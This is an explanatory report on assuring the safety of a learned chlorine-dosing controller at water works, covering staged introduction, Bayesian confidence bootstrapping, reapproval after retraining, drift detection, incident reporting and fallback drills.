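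Water companies can limit the effect of a fault in one model by using several suppliers. If the 43 plants split evenly between two models, a fault in one can affect only about half of them. But each model would take about 17 months to reach 30 controller-years of operation instead of eight, and engineers would have two models to assess and maintain. Tech Policy Press' *How better governance can mitigate future digital outages* warns that badly managed diversity can weaken a system. For most water companies, one well-understood model with independent conventional shut-offs is probably safer than two models that engineers lack the time to study properly.

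Regulators are better placed than individual owners to see a pattern of failures. If each controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, one owner will see a failure about once a decade, while a regulator collecting reports from all 43 plants will see one about every 12 weeks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found at a workshop that infrastructure operators have established channels for sharing cybersecurity information but no clear equivalent for AI safety problems. It wants clearer rules on what counts as an AI incident and when to report it. A water regulator could also record which model version each plant runs, and set one limit on each plant's chance of failure and another on the chance of many plants failing together.

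### Contracts, liability and insurance

An owner without a strong regulator can get some of the same information by contract. Besides the terms on disclosure and switching off AI features, CISA suggests asking the supplier for a list of the product's software components, the location of its hosted models, and a written policy on how it may use the plant's data. For the dosing controller, the most valuable clause would require the supplier to report a dangerous failure at any customer's plant within a day, so that other customers can switch to their fallback controllers.

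The contract should also cover the possibility of the supplier disappearing. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, expects a correction in the AI market at some point and asks what happens to operations if a product suddenly becomes unavailable. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems and benefits from such worries, but the question is fair. The works should keep its own copy of the model and be able to treat water without it.

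Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* reports that when AI injures people, courts typically apply ordinary negligence and product liability law, and ask mainly whether someone took reasonable care in deploying and supervising it. An infrastructure owner therefore can't expect to escape liability by blaming the model. The owner's best evidence of reasonable care may be a dated record of the alternatives considered, the limit applied and the doubts accepted.

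Suppliers often limit what they would owe. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, advises companies to check their contracts for liability caps and disclaimers, the Royal Gazette reports. If the supplier of the dosing controller caps its liability at $500,000, it would cover half a percent of the cost of an overdose that causes $100 million in damage. Removing the cap may not help much if the supplier is too small to pay. A guest on Brookings' *The guiding objective for addressing cyber risk* observes that reducing one party's risk usually moves it elsewhere, often to smaller suppliers who can't bear it.

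Insurers can compare plants across many owners, and they have a direct interest in shared faults. An insurer that covered all 43 plants might collect premiums based on an average loss of $86,000 a year and then face $4.3 billion in claims at once. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* explains that such a loss, unlike a flood, has no natural geographical boundary. Asia Insurance Review cites a report by Lockton Re and Armilla that urges underwriters to look for models shared across their portfolio as well as examine each customer's precautions. An insurer could also charge less for a plant with an independent shut-off, to reward the safeguard that matters most in the example.

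Insurance can't replace the owner's judgement, though. Reinsurance News quotes the Swiss Re Institute as saying that data on losses remain very limited, so a low premium may reflect ignorance or competition more than safety. Zurich's *How to navigate a safe AI transformation* states that a risk must be understood and attributable before anyone can insure it, and autonomous systems make both conditions harder to meet. Insurers may already be refusing cover. In *Underwriting the state*, a former Australian official who writes as mablong recalls hearing from infrastructure companies, including water utilities, that insurers would not cover a proposed use of AI or would do so only on warranties that the company couldn't meet. This is one person's recollection, and an insurer may refuse because it lacks data, not because the plant is dangerous. The owner should still ask why, since the insurer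 may know about failures at other plants that the supplier hasn't disclosed.

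## Introducing the system in stages and keeping its approval valid

The approval in the example depends on 30 controller-years without a dangerous failure, and someone has to run a controller to accumulate them. The safest way to do this is to give the controller authority in stages, so that its early mistakes do little harm. Once granted, the approval remains valid only while the controller, the river and the plant stay close to the conditions the evidence covered.

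### Four stages

In shadow operation, the controller receives live readings and calculates doses but only logs them, while the old controller still runs the pump. At the advice stage, an operator sees each recommended dose and decides whether to use it. The controller then sets the dose itself, first within narrow limits around the old controller's dose and later over the full range that its monitor allows. The thresholds in the table are illustrative.

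| Stage | Evidence gained | Move on when | Move back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | Whether single doses suit real water | A year of logs contains no dose that would have left the band | A dangerous dose sends the model back to its developers |
| Advice | How often operators catch bad recommendations | Operators reject 29 planted errors in a row | An operator accepts a dangerous dose |
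| Narrow control | How the plant responds to the controller's own doses | A full year passes with no dangerous failure and no growing swings | The dose swings, or stays at its limit for an hour |
| Wider authority | How often the controller fails in all approved conditions | Final stage | A dangerous failure (back to shadow) or a drift alarm (back to advice) |

A year of shadow logs holds 105,120 doses but perhaps only one severe storm. Herd and colleagues calculate the remaining uncertainty separately for each situation as W ÷ (n + W), where n is the number of observations and W is usually the number of possible outcomes, here two. If each calm day and each storm counts as one observation, a year leaves an uncertainty of about 0.5 percent for calm water and 67 percent for storms. It would take 18 storms to bring the storm figure down to 10 percent. The owner can avoid waiting 18 years by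 letting the controller advance to the next stage in calm water and keeping it in shadow operation during storms, while the old controller runs the pump.

Operators can't judge 288 recommendations a day, so at the advice stage the controller should recommend a dose about once an hour. Engineers can plant wrong recommendations to measure how well operators check them, while software keeps any that operators accept from reaching the pump. If operators reject 29 planted errors in a row, engineers can be 95 percent confident that operators catch at least nine errors in ten, as the safety calculation assumes. The test probably overstates how many errors operators catch, because people who expect planted errors look harder.

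Under narrow control, the new controller might be allowed to set a dose within 0.3 milligrams per litre of the old controller's. A clean record is then partly due to the limit, so engineers should also log the dose the new controller would have chosen without that limit.

### What shadow operation cannot show

Shadow logs are good for checking doses one at a time. If the old controller adds 2.3 milligrams per litre and the residual is 1.2, the water used up 1.1. A shadow dose of 2.6 would have left 1.5, which is inside the band.

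The check fails for a sequence of doses, because the readings in the log result from the old controller's doses. Suppose the target residual is 1.25 and the learned controller overreacts, changing the dose by two and a half times the measured error. Assume, for simplicity, that each change takes full effect before the next. When the residual is 0.1 too high, the controller cuts the dose by 0.25, which would leave the residual 0.15 too low. This looks harmless in shadow operation, where the old controller brings the residual back to target before the next reading. In real control, the learned controller would have to correct the errors it caused, which would grow from 0.15 to 0.225 and then 0.34. After five corrections, the error would be 0.76, enough to put the water outside the band. Under narrow control, the swings would stop growing at about 0.3, where staff could see them without danger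 to the town.

Assessors of self-driving cars have a similar problem when a safety monitor brakes. Salako and Muhammad explain that analysts must use the log to simulate what would have happened without the braking, sometimes including how other road users would have reacted. The result depends on the simulation model and may not be definitive. The works should likewise run its shadow controller against a simulated tank, but the simulator will be least reliable in storm water.

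### Confidence bootstrapping

Strigini (2025) uses a calculation to show why early exposure should be small. Suppose 90 percent of newly certified airliner types have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, while the other 10 percent have one on about one flight in 100. A passenger on a new type then faces an accident risk of about one in 1,000. A type from the second group would almost certainly have an accident within its first 1,000 flights, so if a new type completes that many without one, the risk on the next flight falls to about 1.5 in 10 million.

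A regulator can therefore approve a system before having confidence in its whole lifetime of operation. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of flying by a small fleet. Experience from those months then supports a claim about the next six, with more aircraft. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, call this confidence bootstrapping and work out how fast the fleet may grow.

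Their method uses conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the worst case that fits an assessor's stated beliefs. Let θ be the prior confidence that the system never fails. For a controller that has run for a time T without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t is at least the lowest value, over all failure rates λ, of

[θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λ(T + t))] ÷ [θ + (1 − θ)e^(−λT)].

The worst-case λ is high enough for the controller to fail soon but low enough for it to have survived so far. If θ is 90 percent, the result stays at about 95 percent for a future period three times as long as the past one. If θ is 92 percent, the same result holds for a period five times as long, so two months without failure support the next ten.

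Bishop and colleagues reserve that kind of belief for very simple systems, such as some safety monitors. For complex systems, they suggest a weaker belief that failures are too rare to matter over the period in question. At the works, an assessor might be 90 percent confident that the controller's failure rate is no more than 0.001 per year. The water company could then introduce the controller as follows.

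| Months | Plants using the controller | Clean plant-months beforehand | Plant-months this supports | Plant-months used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 | 0 | None | 4 |
| 5 to 8 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 to 12 | 12 | 16 | 48 | 48 |
| 13 to 16 | 43 | 64 | 192 | 172 |

Each step after the first carries up to about a 5 percent chance of a dangerous failure, and the last step slightly more, because even 0.001 failures a year adds a little risk. That chance would be far too high for an overdose, but a dangerous failure leads to an overdose only if the operator and the shut-off both fail to prevent it. The company would reach 30 controller-years after about 19 months, compared with eight months if all 43 plants switched at once. In return, a storm in month six that made the model fail would endanger three towns instead of 43.

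Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter, so the company should correct the schedule to make each step last until the plants have operated under the conditions expected in the next one.

Adding units also uses up the supported time faster. If new units enter service at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of the elapsed time. If past operation supports k times as much further operation, the system will complete that further operation in √(k + 1) − 1 times the time already elapsed. For k = 5, this multiple is about 1.45, so a year without failures supports about another year and a half.

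A single failure ends the confidence, because it contradicts the belief the calculation is based on. That response is reasonable early on but unhelpful in a large fleet, where even an acceptably safe system will eventually fail. The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes.

### What survives a new version

Retraining breaks that assumption. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) say that IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only from an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict, since small changes rarely make a reliable system unreliable, but they acknowledge that it is hard to say how much the old evidence should still count.

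How far evidence about an old system supports its replacement depends on how sure the assessor is that the replacement is no worse. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an assessor who is 99 percent confident that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90 percent confident that its replacement is no worse. Before any tests of the replacement, the worst-case expected failure probability is 0.11, because the assessor hasn't ruled out a system that always fails. Ten successful tests reduce it to 0.005, and 1,000 to about 0.001. Further tests can't reduce it below the 0.001 claimed for the old system.

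This is encouraging for a replacement shut-off at the works, which has a target of 1.5×10^-3, because engineers could run 1,000 ten-minute tests in a week. It helps much less with the controller, which has to handle storms that engineers can't produce on demand.

Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor who treats the new version as exactly like the old one, and updates their confidence from there, can be too optimistic even if the new version is certainly no worse. An improvement may turn a very bad system into a moderately bad one, which is more likely to pass the tests.

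Old evidence also replaces less new testing than its volume suggests. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines an unchanged self-driving car moving from winter to summer conditions, with 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In its example, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off. The paper leaves software updates to future work. Salako and colleagues found that a very long old record can even increase the testing required, because the stated beliefs don't rule out a new system that is bad precisely when the old one was excellent.

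Their work also helps to rank kinds of change. Adding an independent safety device gives strong grounds for believing that the new system is no worse than the old one, since it should fail only where the old one did. Fixing a known bug gives weaker grounds, because fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. Retraining probably gives weaker grounds than either, because it can alter every parameter at once.

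| Evidence | What to do after retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof of the dose limits | Repeat it on the new file |
| Tests on recorded storms | Repeat them, and add storms that the developer has never seen |
| Year of past readings | Run both versions on it and examine every dose that differs noticeably |
| Shadow operation and narrow control | Repeat both, for a shorter time if the doses rarely differ |
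| Shut-off and sensor tests | Keep them if the hardware and settings are unchanged |

If the company retrains because of a dangerous failure, it may want to restart the record. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that it is more conservative to count the failure and assume that the fix changed nothing. At the works, supporting a claim of 0.1 failures a year requires 47 controller-years if there has been one failure. If that failure came after ten years, counting it requires 37 more years, while a fresh start requires 30. But if it came after 25 years, counting it requires only 22 more, while a fresh start still requires 30, so the company should calculate both and use the longer.

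### Approving changes in advance

Repeating the whole approval for each new version is slow and can discourage a developer from correcting known faults. The US medical regulator, the FDA, offers an alternative in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), under which a device maker submits a plan for future changes along with the device. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan contains the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The maker can then introduce each covered change without a new application, though the guidance also specifies which changes still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports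 that an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for adopting such plans.

The owner of the works could write a similar plan. It might let the developer refit the same type of model to new plant records, as long as the inputs and dose limits don't change and the new version passes tests with pass marks set in advance. A new sensor, a wider dose range or a different type of model would need full reapproval.

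An advance plan depends on good tests, so someone other than the developer should withhold a new set of storms from the developer to test each version. Small changes can also accumulate. If each of ten updates raises the dose by 2 percent, the tenth version doses 22 percent more than the approved one. The tests should therefore compare every version with the originally approved model as well as its predecessor.

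Full reapproval is less of a burden for the works than it might be for a hospital, because the works can use its fallback controller wherever version 4 has a known fault while version 5 is under review. An advance plan saves effort on routine refits with little loss of safety, but an owner with a good fallback has little reason to extend the plan to larger changes.

CISA recommends continually refining models with new plant data. For a component with a safety role, this conflicts with the need for a stable record. The owner should update the model only when the expected improvement justifies losing evidence gathered on the current version.

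### When the vendor changes the model silently

All of this assumes that the owner knows about the change. In the North American grid, the reliability standard CIP-010 requires owners of important control systems to keep a baseline of each system's configuration, such as its software versions and open network ports, and to authorise changes to it. A vendor who updates a hosted model may alter none of these items. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that the recommendations an operator sees can then change without the utility's change process detecting it. The same can happen when a vendor turns on a feature in a product approved years earlier, or an employee connects an approved tool to a new data source.

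Some AI tools also fall outside the standards' scope. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that sells help with these standards, advises utilities to first list the tools they run and what each one connects to. It then suggests they ask which changes to models, prompts, data sources and permissions could alter the tools' behaviour, and whether anyone tests and approves those changes against a known baseline.

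For the dosing controller, the simplest protection is to run a local copy of the model and check the file's digital fingerprint every day. If the vendor insists on hosting the model, the plant can send it the same 50 invented sets of readings each morning. A model with fixed parameters should return the same doses, apart from tiny rounding differences. A larger difference means something has changed, and the plant should return to conventional control until the vendor explains it. The test can miss a change that affects only readings outside those 50 sets, so the contract should also forbid unannounced updates.

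### Detecting drift

The model can also lose accuracy without being modified, because the river changes. CISA suggests statistical process control, which raises an alarm when a measurement differs from its usual value by more than chance would readily explain.

Suppose the works compares each predicted residual with a later laboratory measurement and averages the errors for each day. While the model is sound, these daily averages centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 milligrams per litre. If they follow a normal distribution and the days are independent, an alarm set at three standard deviations, or 0.15, goes off by chance on 0.27 percent of days, which is about once a year at one plant or 42 times a year across 43 plants. The table shows how the alarm limit affects the time needed to notice a lasting error of 0.05.

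| Check | Alarm limit | False alarms at one plant | Average time to notice the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily average | 0.15 | One a year | 44 days |
| Daily average | 0.10 | One every 22 days | 6 days |
| Weekly average | 0.057 | One every 7 years | 19 days |

The weekly check does better than the first daily one on both counts because averaging cancels much of the random variation. Errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar, so false alarms would be more frequent in practice than in the table. Engineers should set the limit using the plant's own records.

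None of these checks is fast enough for a sudden storm or spill, so the monitor and the shut-off still have to handle those. The laboratory measurement is also important because, if the works compared predictions only with the residual sensor, a slow fault in that sensor could hide the drift or be mistaken for it.

### Reporting incidents

A drift alarm, a dangerous failure or a dose that the monitor blocked at the last moment should trigger a report. The report should include the model version, the readings and doses from the preceding hours, the state of the water, and what the operator saw and did. Staff should save these data before anyone restarts or retrains the controller, because a retrained model can't reproduce the old one's mistake.

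Civil aviation has required reports of serious incidents for decades. Bishop and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen continuously over that time, although aircraft and training have also improved. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives providers of high-risk systems at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and 15 days for most other serious incidents. Both periods start when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so they don't limit how long discovery takes. Ampyx Cyber asks utilities how quickly they would know if an AI tool misused its current access. The works can measure this by recording how long staff take to notice each planted error.

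### Practising the return to conventional control

Operators can move back a stage only if the old controller still works. If the idle controller develops a hidden fault once in ten years and operators test it once a year, the fault stays hidden for six months on average, and the controller is out of order about 5 percent of the time. Monthly tests reduce that to about 0.4 percent.

The most convincing test is to run the plant on conventional control for one full day a month. If the system saves $200,000 a year, this costs about $6,600 a year. The works should rotate the day among shifts and seasons, so that every operator makes the switch and some do so when the water is dirty. Staff should time the switch and include one drill in which the network is down and they can't reach the supplier.

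CISA also advises operators to maintain a known good state that they can restore from a backup. At the works, that means storing the approved model file, its settings and the fallback's settings where a faulty update can't overwrite them. If a drill fails, the learned controller should lose its wider authority until the next drill succeeds, because it was approved on the assumption that the plant could run without it.
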